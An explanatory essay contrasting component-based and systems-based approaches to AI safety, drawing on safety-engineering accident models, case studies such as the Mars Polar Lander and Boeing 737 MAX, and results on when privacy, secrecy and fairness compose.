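# Systems-Based and Component-Based Approaches to AI Safety

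## What does each approach examine?

Systems-based and component-based approaches to AI safety are two ways of finding out whether an AI is safe to use. A component-based approach starts with the trained model, or the machinery inside it, to work out what that part could cause. A systems-based approach starts with the harms people want to prevent where the AI runs, then traces the combinations of software, people and circumstances that could cause them. A developer can use both, but people disagree about which kind of evidence should count, and how much, when someone claims that an AI is safe.

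The distinction comes from safety engineering and predates modern AI. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) traces the component-based approach to industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly controlled settings. Engineers there divided a process into parts or steps, worked out how each could fail, and combined the results to assess the whole. This worked poorly for complex systems, in which software and people interact with much more freedom, so a systems-based approach developed in response. Its best-known figure is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose accident model STAMP treats safety as a problem of control rather than of preventing parts from failing. Weidinger and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, argued that people who test generative AI (AI that produces text,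 images, sound or video) also needed to move from a component-based to a systems-based approach.

### Inside a model

The models in question are neural networks, which are very large calculations arranged in layers of simple units called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight that sets how much it counts, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Instead of people setting the weights by hand, a training algorithm checks the network's output on a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network in which early layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. A language model takes in text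 and predicts the text that should come next.

Interpretability is the study of a model's weights and internal activity. The weights usually stay fixed after training. The activity is the set of numbers that the neurons pass along for a particular input, so it changes with every message. A representation is a pattern of activity that carries information about something. The activity of a layer with a thousand neurons is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space that researchers link to one concept. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a step of the calculation.

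### Five levels of study

Features and circuits are the smallest level at which researchers study safety. The next level is the model, meaning the trained network alone. The AI system adds everything through which the model acts: the standing instructions that precede a user's message, the tools it can call, content filters, the interface, monitoring, and the people who pass its outputs on. The level beyond that includes the organisation around the system, with its workloads and incentives, and users with their own purposes. The widest level is society, including its labour markets, news media and public institutions.

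False information can be studied at several levels. A researcher who studies features might ask whether a model's activity differs between false and true sentences. Tests of the model measure how often it produces falsehoods. At the level of the AI system, researchers can examine whether the application labels machine-made text or checks it against a source. Whether people believe a falsehood depends on who reads it and in what situation, and whether public knowledge suffers depends partly on whether people trust institutions to correct the record. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation in a similar way to explain their scheme, which sorts evaluations into capability, human interaction and systemic impact. They surveyed the evaluations that they could find up to October 2023 and found that most examined capability, while few examined human interaction or systemic impact.

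The boundaries between levels are less settled than a list suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, along with the academic literature, and finds the line between model and system ambiguous throughout. Sun, Parker and colleagues propose that a model consists of trained parameters (chiefly the weights) and an architecture (the plan by which the layers connect), and that a system is the model plus other parts, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Other writers use "AI system" differently. Weidinger and colleagues use it to mean a model, perhaps with filters, that is ready for someone to build into a product. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) includes procurement, review procedures, workplace culture and political and economic forces. Two people can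 therefore agree that an AI system must be safe when one means only a model with filters and the other includes the company that uses it.

Courts and regulators have had to deal with the ambiguity between a model and the system built around it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the parts added around the model had elicited the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT over the personal data used in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, which changed the service but may have left the personal data embedded in the model.

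### Two meanings of "component"

"Component" can mean the model, as one part of a deployed service, or the features and circuits inside the model. Many disputes shift between these meanings, though a result about one kind of component does not settle a question about the other. A critic who argues that safe components do not add up to a safe system usually means the model. An interpretability researcher may reply that she does study interactions, since she traces how features combine to produce an answer. She is right about interactions inside the network, but her work does not cover the screen, the user or the employer.

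Testing a model's behaviour in isolation counts as component-based, even though the tester never looks inside, because it examines the model apart from its surroundings. An example is sending a model ten thousand dangerous requests and counting the refusals. Kroll and colleagues also place robustness and benchmark scores for fairness, safety or alignment in this category. They treat these as properties of the model that a tester can check from outside, and that are necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. They also warn against treating a large model as one simple part, because it combines a great many components, inputs and human decisions.

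Robustness shows how such a property works, because it has an exact form. The textbook chapter *Safety*, written for people who build software around machine learning, puts it like this. Let *f* be the model, *d* a measure of how far apart two inputs are, and ε a small distance. The model is robust at an input *x* if

*d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε implies *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) for every other input *x*′.

For example, a model should still answer "stop sign" when a photograph of a stop sign is slightly blurred. Engineers can test this condition and sometimes prove that it holds for a given input. The condition does not cover the car, the road or the pedestrian, so engineers cannot use it alone to determine whether a wrong answer would hurt somebody.

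Even a test of "the model alone" involves more than the model, because someone has to choose the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a conference with participants from 13 countries, warns that results may depend substantially on such choices once a model has tools, memory and long tasks, and asks testers to document them. *AI Safety* (2026) points out that the component examined may be a bare model or an agent (an AI that takes actions over many steps) with its own guardrails, and that a system one team has checked can become a component in what the next team builds. Whether an analysis is component-based depends on how much it covers of the setting where harm would occur.

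### Loss, hazard, reliability and safety

Four terms from safety engineering recur throughout the debate. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to hazard analysis, defines a loss as unacceptable harm to something that stakeholders value. Losses include deaths, injuries, property damage, pollution, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions in its surroundings are bad enough. For example, a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material is in a hazardous state, but whether people die also depends on the wind and the distance to the closest town. Analysts focus on hazards rather than waiting for losses because the plant's engineers can control the release but not these outside conditions. The definition excludes states that a system must enter to do its job, so being in flight is not a hazard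 for an aircraft, even though an aircraft in flight can crash.

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Whether something has failed therefore depends on its specification. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. The book defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. Hardly anything is safe by this strict definition, and *Safety* adopts the working definition that most engineers use, which is reducing risk to an acceptably low level.

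Even in simple machinery, greater reliability doesn't always mean greater safety. *Safety* uses Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the burst may occur at a higher pressure and do more damage. A valve that releases gas may protect people better, even on a tank with thinner walls. Machine-learned models add a further difficulty because they have no meaningful functional specification, and for some tasks nobody can say what a correct output would be. When developers report a model's reliability, they usually give its error rate on a set of test cases, which applies to real use only to the extent that real use resembles those cases.

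In another of Leveson's examples, a man in an empty desert points a gun away from himself and fires. The gun is reliable, and the act is safe because no one is in range. If he fires the same gun in the same way in a crowded shopping mall, it works just as reliably, but people may die. Even a thorough inspection of the gun could not reveal this difference, because it comes from the setting.

The example shows that nobody can judge whether a use is safe from the part alone, but the part still matters. A water pistol would be harmless in both places, and a gun that goes off when dropped is worse than one that doesn't, especially in the mall. Weidinger and colleagues take roughly this position on AI. They describe capability tests as critical but insufficient, an early indication of harm that evaluators can interpret only when they know who uses the AI and for what. *Safety* goes further and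 holds that a machine-learned model, like any software, cannot be unsafe by itself.

### An example: repeat prescriptions

In a hypothetical example, a medical practice uses a language model to handle requests for repeat prescriptions. When a patient sends a message, software combines it with the patient's record and standing instructions and passes everything to the model, which drafts a prescription with a drug, a dose and a quantity. A nurse reviews the draft on a screen and approves, corrects or rejects it. A pharmacy system then carries out whatever the nurse has approved. One loss to prevent is injury to a patient from the wrong medicine. A corresponding hazard is an approved order, waiting in the pharmacy system, for a dose that is dangerous for that patient. The order is not yet a loss because a pharmacist might query it or the patient might notice that the tablets look different.

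A component-based analyst would begin with the model. She might run it on several thousand old requests for which doctors have supplied the right answer, and count wrong drugs and wrong doses separately. She would reword or translate the messages to see whether the drafts change. She could search the model's internal activity for a representation of the patient's poor kidney function and check whether it affects the dose in the draft. She could also test how the model responds when a message contains text that resembles an instruction to it. She could do all of these studies before the practice hires a nurse, because they test only the model.

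The systems-based analyst begins with the injured patient and asks how the dangerous order got through. Does the nurse see the patient's message, or only the draft? How many drafts does she review in an hour, and is it quicker to approve one than to reject it? If a hospital stopped one of the drugs last week, how long does the record take to show the change? Does the pharmacy system check doses itself, or does it rely on the nurse's approval? The analyst also asks about the opposite problem, in which a request stalls and a patient runs out of medicine she needs. Some of these failures can cause harm without any error by the model, since a draft that accurately follows an outdated record can injure someone.

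*Safety* calls the two directions forward and backward analysis, and recommends interleaving them. The approaches differ in more than direction, because a systems-based analysis must examine the interactions among the parts as well as their failures. *Engineering a Safer World* considers a top-down search inadequate if it works back from the injury but looks only for parts that broke.

For the route to injury that runs through a bad draft, the two analysts' findings fit into one expression:

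P(injury by this route) = P(dangerous draft) × P(nurse approves it, given that it is dangerous) × P(patient comes to harm, given that she approved it).

If one draft in 200 contains a dangerous dose and the nurse lets one in ten of those through, a practice with 400 drafts a week sends a dangerous order to the pharmacy about once every five weeks. The component-based analyst can estimate how often the model writes a dangerous draft, at least for requests like those she tested, and her work on the kidney representation may explain why it does. She still has to show that what she found inside the model leads to harm in use, when a nurse and a pharmacy system stand between the draft and the patient. The systems-based analyst can describe in detail how a tired nurse would miss a dangerous draft at the end of a shift, but he still has to estimate how likely the model is to write one.

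## Why can a system cause harm when none of its parts has failed?

The formula for the repeat-prescription example treats an injury as a sequence of events, each leading to the next. Engineers call this an event-chain model, and it suits injuries that begin with an error. It is less useful for the draft that accurately follows an outdated record, because the AI model, the nurse and the pharmacy system may all have followed their instructions. Safety engineers and sociologists have argued for decades about how to explain such accidents, and much of the case for a systems-based approach to AI rests on their answers.

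### Accidents as chains of failures

An analyst builds an event chain by working backwards from the loss. *Engineering a Safer World* gives one for the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where toxic methyl isocyanate gas killed 2,000 people by conservative estimates. A worker washed out some pipes, but nobody had inserted the disk meant to back up the valves. Water leaked into a tank of the chemical, an explosion followed, a relief valve opened, and the wind carried the escaping gas to where people lived. On this view, engineers can prevent an accident by breaking any link in the chain with a more reliable part, a spare or a barrier.

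Failure mode and effects analysis works from the bottom up. An engineer lists every part and the ways it could fail, then works out what each failure would do to the rest of the machine. To build a fault tree, she starts with the accident and traces its possible causes down to failures of single parts whose probabilities she can estimate. If two parts have to fail together, with probabilities *p* and *q*, that branch has probability *pq*. If either failure is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

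Both formulas assume that the failures are independent. If each of an aircraft's three engines has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing oil pressure on a flight, the tree gives a one-in-a-trillion chance that all three will lose it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a Lockheed L-1011 out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines because the mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three newly installed oil plugs.

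In the Swiss cheese model, associated with the psychologist James Reason, an organisation's defences are like slices of cheese, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Kroll and colleagues group it with the older models because, they say, it assumes failures are random. This is a little unfair to Reason, who held that designers and managers can leave holes open years before an accident, but his model still explains accidents by failed defences.

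These methods work well for physical breakdowns in fairly simple machines. Leveson objects that they let an analyst leave out earlier causes, because the analyst has to decide where the chain of events begins. In 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed, taking control cables with it, and the pilot landed safely only through great skill. Several groups of investigators and engineers recommended changes to the aircraft's design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing it shut. Almost two years later the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died.

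### Normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents that focused less on a system's parts than on the connections between them. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It has tight coupling if a change in one part rapidly affects many others. When a system has both, small failures combine and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were inherent in the system's design.

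Perrow also thought that extra safety devices could make things worse by adding complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. He concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident in one would be catastrophic.

Other researchers came to a more hopeful view by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, including US air traffic control and the crews of two aircraft carriers. They attributed these organisations' good records to shared priorities, constant learning, backups for equipment and people, and a willingness to let junior staff act. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

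Dulac and colleagues reject both positions. They object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding spares and backups. Designers can also replace a hazardous material, loosen the coupling between parts, or fit an interlock, a device that physically blocks an unsafe action. They don't have to foresee every accident either, because some safeguards help whatever the cause, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks.

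Dulac and colleagues disagree with the high-reliability researchers, arguing that the organisations those researchers studied were never tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its flights. The people in these organisations also know nearly everything technical about their work. Nobody could say the same of the Space Shuttle, which NASA flew with more than 3,000 waivers, each allowing flight despite a problem that engineers had not completely resolved.

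In *Safety-III*, a paper on health care, Leveson writes that organisations which followed high-reliability principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years. She cites the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Two disasters are not enough to judge the principles without also counting the organisations that followed them and had no disasters.

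The dispute also shows that Perrow's theory is hard to test. He predicted accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems, and air traffic control looked like a counterexample until Dulac and colleagues classified it as loosely coupled. They may well be right, but the prediction tests the theory only if someone rates a system's coupling before looking at its accident record. Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson that added controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system, and they also recommend high-reliability habits such as treating near misses as information.

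### Safety as control

Leveson's model, STAMP, begins with safety constraints, which are limits on behaviour that keep a system out of hazardous states. At Bhopal, the constraint was that methyl isocyanate must not come into contact with water. Each constraint needs something to enforce it, such as a physical barrier, a procedure or a controller. A controller is a person, program or organisation that acts on a process to keep it within limits. It needs feedback about the process and a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state.

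The nurse who reviews prescriptions is a controller in this sense. She acts by approving or rejecting drafts, and she gets feedback from the screen. Her process model is what she believes about the patient. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) reduces the requirements for a controller to four conditions. It must have a goal, which includes the constraints it has to enforce, be able to affect the process, be able to observe the state of the process, and have a model of the process.

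According to Leveson, accidents often happen when a controller's model of the process no longer matches the process. The controller may then give an unsafe command, withhold one that safety requires, give a command at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Analysts use STPA, the hazard-analysis procedure built on STAMP, to search a design for such commands before an accident.

Controllers also supervise other controllers. A manager oversees operators and a regulator oversees companies, and each needs feedback from the level below. Dulac and colleagues cite the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven, as an example. The province had earlier eliminated a government laboratory that tested water. The private companies that took over did not have to report bacterial contamination to the responsible ministries, so officials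 could no longer see the process they were supposed to control. Tracing the chain of events from the bacteria onward would miss this, because the closure did harm by removing information and had no visible effect on the day.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 during its descent to the planet's surface. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown and trigger shutdown of the descent engines. Investigators believe that the sensors produced brief false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, and that the software treated these as a touchdown and cut the engines. The engines probably shut down about 130 feet up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour.

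An analyst using STAMP starts with the loss of the spacecraft and then states the constraint that the lander must not hit the surface with more than a certain force. To meet it, the engines have to keep running until the craft has landed. The controller is the onboard software, its command is "shut down the engines", and its feedback comes from the leg sensors. For this purpose, its process model has a single entry, which records whether the craft has landed. When the legs unfolded, that entry changed while the craft was still in the air, so the software gave the shutdown command, which would have been correct on the ground.

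The analyst next asks why the process model could go wrong. Noise from the legs was normal and expected, so the legs had not failed. The software engineers had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, and their program responded as specified. *Engineering a Safer World* calls this a component interaction accident because both parts met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how one would affect the other.

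An analyst using STAMP then examines how people built, tested and managed the lander, because testing and management are controls too. The aviation reporter Graham Warwick wrote that testing had not revealed the false signals because the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, and that nobody repeated the tests with the correct wiring. An outside panel estimated that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%. STAMP includes these facts in the same explanation as the false signals, whereas an analyst who drew an event chain could reasonably stop at the software.

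The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a less clear-cut example than textbooks suggest. The lander was not designed to communicate during its descent, so the Special Review Board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had to reconstruct what happened from tests and analysis for its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* records that the board found "compelling evidence" for early engine shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it. Other plausible causes included an unsurvivable landing site and a heat shield damaged by a micrometeoroid. The best-known accident without a failed part is therefore a probable reconstruction. The miswired sensors in the tests were also an ordinary component fault, even if they did not cause the loss.

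Whether the software failed is also debatable. Warwick quotes the investigators as blaming "inadequate software design and test", and Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) reported that one more line of code would have fixed the problem. Leveson would answer that the program met its requirements and that the requirements were wrong. Both descriptions fit the facts, because whether something counts as a failure depends on the specification it is judged against.

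An accident can be traced to a part even if safety is an emergent property. Kroll and colleagues call a property emergent if it has a compact description at the level of the whole but becomes needlessly complicated to express in terms of the parts, so a description in terms of parts is awkward but still possible. Investigators traced the lander accident to a single missing line of code. But the line was needed because of how the legs behaved, so an engineer could not have found the omission by checking the program against its requirements.

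According to *Safety-III*, studying parts separately works only when taking the system apart doesn't distort the property of interest and the interactions between parts are fully known and relatively simple. Leveson thinks modern systems seldom meet these conditions, though computer scientists have proved results about combining parts in some cases where the conditions hold.

### A subsystem with a good record

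Evidence that a part works safely in one system can also mislead people when they move the part to another. In Kroll and colleagues' account of the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing was under business pressure and suppressed many of the safety activities around a new subsystem. It argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in the KC-46, a military tanker, was sufficient evidence of safety. But the subsystem differed in key ways on the 737 MAX, and nobody told the pilots about the differences. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

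The tanker's record could have been perfectly accurate and still been little help in assessing the 737 MAX. The 737 MAX crashes did involve a part failure, however. In both, the subsystem, flight-control software known as MCAS, acted on false readings from a single sensor. Checking the sensor mattered, and so did the design decision that let one bad reading have so much effect.

Studying parts still matters even if, as Leveson's slogan puts it, high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". That position is closer than it sounds to Kroll and colleagues' view that component checks are necessary. *Engineering a Safer World* describes old railway signals in which weights pulled the arm to "stop" if the control cable broke. The railway could be safe with an unreliable cable, but its engineers could count on this only because they knew what a broken cable would do.

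The Mars lander's software engineers needed the same sort of knowledge about the legs. Leveson herself writes in *Safety-III* that systems theory should add to the study of individual components, not replace it.

### Explaining and predicting

A more serious objection to STAMP is that it can explain any accident, so it doesn't help analysts predict a particular one. If a loss occurs, some constraint must have gone unenforced, more or less by definition, and an analyst with hindsight can nearly always name one.

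Leveson argues in the model's defence that engineers are supposed to use it before an accident. Dulac and colleagues argue that a thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accident even though nobody can predict every scenario. To test whether the method is useful in this way, groups of analysts would have to examine the same design using different methods, without knowing what later went wrong, and someone would have to check which hazards each group found.

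Accident statistics are poor evidence of whether systems-based methods work. In *Safety-III*, Leveson credits a holistic approach with large falls in aviation accidents, but aircraft, training and navigation all improved over the same decades. She also says that systems-theoretic methods in particular have only recently started to become the usual approach for the most complex systems, so most of the improvement cannot be due to them. Kroll and colleagues add that any study of risk reduction faces the problem that a period without accidents does not show that precautions worked, even though an accident shows that they failed.

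### From aircraft to AI

Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applies Leveson's lessons to AI and argues that nobody can make an AI system safe through choices about the model alone. One of his examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. Developers may adjust the model until its outputs pass a statistical fairness test. But if officers still use their discretion to make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol too heavily, those arrests enter the records, which developers may use to train the next version. The bias then returns through a feedback loop that a one-time test of the model's outputs would not cover.

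A fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016 is more like the Mars lander case. The car was on Autopilot when a tractor-trailer crossed the highway in front of it. US investigators found that the car's control system "was not designed to, and could not," identify the crossing truck, and that the design let the driver disengage for long periods. Dobbe proposes constraints on both the part and its use. Tesla could make predictable obstacles like a crossing truck detectable, or restrict the vision system to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard. It would also have to prevent drivers from disengaging for so long.

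Kroll and colleagues describe a case in which a model may have performed its task well. Developers in the United States built the model to decide which high-risk patients should get additional care, and used the cost of past treatment as a measure of how ill each patient was. Much less had been spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would have missed the problem, but comparing its scores with patients' actual health could have revealed it without any study of the hospital.

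Dobbe's account of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is less convincing as an argument for the method. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and the country's data protection authority concluded that officials had used a risk classification system. Dobbe says that the system lacked a proper process model because it did not represent what a false accusation would do to a family. That seems right, but a better model would have helped only if someone with authority had wanted to protect the families and had written that down as a constraint. Kroll and colleagues make the related point that a STAMP analysis is valid only within the scope its analysts choose.

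The phrase "no part failed" is also hard to apply to learned models. A language model has no full specification, so someone could say after almost any accident that it had not failed, but this would not show that the cause lay outside the model. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP needs changes for systems that people specify through examples instead of explicit procedures.

Most boldly, they reject questions of risk "from AI", whether that means AI as a disaster in itself or the dangers of hypothetical future inventions. They object especially when such questions draw attention away from how risk arises in real systems. Part of this follows from accident theory, because a model can hurt people only through some connection to the world, which an analyst should identify. The rest is a judgement about where researchers should spend their time, and STAMP does not support it. *Engineering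 a Safer World* includes the behaviour of individual components among the sources of loss, alongside failures, outside disturbances and interactions. An AI agent that issues commands is a controller, so by Dobbe's first condition the analyst has to establish what goal it is pursuing, using evidence about the model itself rather than the developer's specification.

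## When can the safety of a whole be inferred from its parts?

Leveson accepts that engineers can study parts separately when the parts interact in simple, fully known ways. Computer scientists have made the question more exact by asking it about one property at a time, such as secrecy. A property is composable if a system always has it when every part does. Weight limits combine almost as easily. If a van carries 50 boxes of at most 20 kilograms each, we know without weighing the load that it is at most a tonne. Secrecy and fairness are harder to infer from the parts.

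### Assumptions and guarantees

Few parts work properly in all surroundings, so an engineer usually attaches a condition to what a part guarantees. Assume-guarantee reasoning combines such conditional promises:

If part 1 ensures *G* whenever its surroundings satisfy *A*, and part 2 ensures *A*, then together they ensure *G*.

In the prescription example, part 1 could be a dose checker in the pharmacy system. *G* is that no order goes out above the dose limit set by a kidney test from the past month. The checker can ensure *G* only if *A* is true, meaning that every kidney result it receives is less than a month old. If part 2, the record system, withholds older results, the practice can infer *G* without testing the two together. If it passes on old results, *G* may be false even when the checker does what its designers promised. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in this way, because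 its software relied on a condition that its legs didn't meet.

The rule covers dependence in only one direction. If the record system also relied on the checker, each guarantee would depend on the other and the argument could be circular. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) describes a principle by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport for inferring whether a whole meets its specification from the specifications of its interacting parts. Their specifications include restrictions on a part's inputs. If a part receives a prohibited input, it can do anything without violating its specification.

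For the dose checker, *A* takes one line to write. A language model accepts any text, so *A* would have to describe all the messages for which the model behaves well, and nobody knows exactly which messages those are. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that stating what a system assumes about its surroundings is often the hardest and most error-prone part of engineering it, even without AI. They add that for a general-purpose model, analysts would have to consider every function people might ask it to perform and every setting in which they might ask.

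Developers can narrow the setting in which a system is used. A carmaker might approve its self-driving software only for motorways, but the software then has to detect when it has left the motorway. Text inputs are harder to restrict. A system meant only for patients' messages about repeat prescriptions may receive one that also mentions chest pain or includes a paragraph pasted from a website.

Attackers make the problem worse because they look for inputs that the designers left out. McLean notes that security researchers usually require a system to accept every input, instead of assuming that bad ones won't arrive. A chatbot open to the public has to meet much the same standard.

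### Privacy, secrecy and fairness

Differential privacy is a well-behaved property. It applies to statistics that an organisation publishes after adding random noise, and it limits how much they can reveal about any one person. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of data that differ in one person's record and any set of possible results *S*,

P(result in *S*, using the first data set) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result in *S*, using the second).

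A small ε means that the results would have been almost as likely without that person's data. If an organisation makes two releases with independent noise, the factors multiply to give *e*^ε₁ × *e*^ε₂ = *e*^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the privacy losses add up. Ten releases with ε = 0.1 have a combined loss of at most 1. The factor is about 1.1 for each release and about 2.7 for all ten. The whole is less private than any of its parts, but the organisation can calculate the limit in advance and stop publishing when it reaches that limit. It can do this only for releases it knows about. If a hospital and an insurer publish statistics about the same people, the sum still limits the total loss, but they may not know what the sum is.

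Noninterference is a confidentiality property for systems that handle both secret and public information. In a deterministic system, where the inputs fix the outputs, deleting all the secret inputs must leave the public outputs unchanged. One generalisation, for systems in which the same inputs can produce different outputs, requires whatever a member of the public sees to be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) addresses what happens to such properties when systems that have them are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report to which McCullough contributed, gives an example in which connecting two secure machines creates a leak.

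Machine A sends and receives secret messages and counts them. At some point it publicly outputs "stop", and then outputs whether the count was odd or even. This reveals nothing about the secret messages A received, because A also sends secret messages at unpredictable times, so the count could be odd or even whatever it received. Machine B works in the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of outputting it.

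An engineer then connects the machines so that each one's own secret messages go to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Every secret message between them now adds one to both counts, so the counts must agree unless a secret message has come in from outside. If A announces "odd" and B announces "even", anyone listening can infer that at least one secret message came from outside. Each machine's unpredictable messages used to hide its inputs, but they no longer do because both machines now count those messages.

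Brackin and colleagues deal with this by requiring each machine to satisfy a stricter property called restrictiveness, under which a secret input must not affect how the machine responds to the next public input. Machine B fails this test because a secret message that arrives just before "stop" changes its answer. Restrictive machines remain restrictive when engineers connect them. For the deterministic machines in the original definition of noninterference, the two properties are the same, so the problem arises only in the generalised version. When a property doesn't compose, engineers can sometimes still analyse the parts by finding a stronger property that does.

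McLean explains why secrecy causes trouble when many other requirements don't. An engineer can check that a lift never moves with its doors open by examining each run separately, since any run in which it does is a violation. Secrecy depends on the whole set of possible runs, because it requires that other secret inputs could have led to the same public output. A machine that might produce any public output, whatever its secret input, reveals nothing. If a programmer limits it to the runs in which it copies its secret input to the public screen, it reveals that input, although each of those runs was possible before. Abadi and Lamport's principle covers properties that an engineer can check run by run, so it doesn't apply directly to secrecy.

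How the parts are connected also matters. McLean shows that one version, generalised noninterference, is preserved when systems form a one-way chain, each passing its output to the next. If the second system also sends something back to the first, whether the property holds depends on the particular systems. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) prove McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback, and give a method of connecting systems that preserves it when there is feedback. An AI agent that reads the results of its own commands is in a feedback loop, so the theorem for systems without feedback wouldn't cover it.

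Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, found that fairness can be lost when fair decisions compete. They mainly use a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a decision must have similar chances of each outcome. If *D*(*u*, *v*) measures how different two people are for that purpose, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*ᵤ and *p*ᵥ are their chances of a "yes", the rule is

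|*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ursula and Vera are equally qualified for a job, and that the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement with probability 0.8. A grocery-delivery firm bids for Ursula with probability 0.6 and for Vera with probability 0.1. This is fair by the firm's own measure, because Ursula is much more likely to want groceries delivered. The web page has room for one advertisement, and the grocer outbids the employer whenever both bid. Ursula sees the job advertisement only if the grocer doesn't bid, so her chance is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Vera's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Neither advertiser has treated them unfairly, but Vera is more than twice as likely to see the job advertisement.

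Dwork and Ilvento proved that, for almost any pair of tasks, there are fair advertisers whose competition produces an unfair result, whatever rule the website uses to choose between them. The website can avoid this by picking one advertiser at random before either bids and applying only that advertiser's decision. If each advertiser were equally likely to be picked, Ursula and Vera would each see the job advertisement with probability 0.4, though the space would sometimes stay empty. Dwork and Ilvento also showed that parts that look unfair on their own can form a fair whole. Testing the parts separately is therefore not enough to determine whether the system is fair.

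Differential privacy and individual fairness both work by comparing one person's case with another, but only differential privacy is guaranteed to carry over from the parts of a system to the whole. An engineer therefore can't tell from a property's general form whether it will carry over. Somebody has to define the property exactly, then prove that it does or find a counterexample. Much of what people mean by a "safe" chatbot isn't defined exactly enough to do either.

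### Safeguards that fail together

Analysts can also combine the parts' failure probabilities, but only if they know how the failures are related. For example, if a system has three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous cases, and they fail independently, then 0.1% of dangerous cases get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause. For example, all three may rely on the same language model, which misreads an unusual phrase. The shared cause then accounts for 1% of all dangerous cases, and all three safeguards miss every one of them. In the other 99%, each safeguard misses 9 cases in 99, or about 9.1%, and the misses are independent. The total is

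0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107, or about 1.07%.

Out of 10,000 dangerous cases, 107 get through instead of 10, even though each safeguard scores the same as before when tested alone. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would still make all four fail together in 1% of cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can establish independence at the level that critical systems need. Designers may hope to multiply the failure rates of two systems built differently, but testing whether they can would take infeasibly long. Some situations are also hard for any system to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a self-driving taxi, and ask whether any set of tests would have included that. Engineers can gain modest confidence in independence and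 look for signs that it is absent. Different designs usually help, but it is very difficult to say how much.

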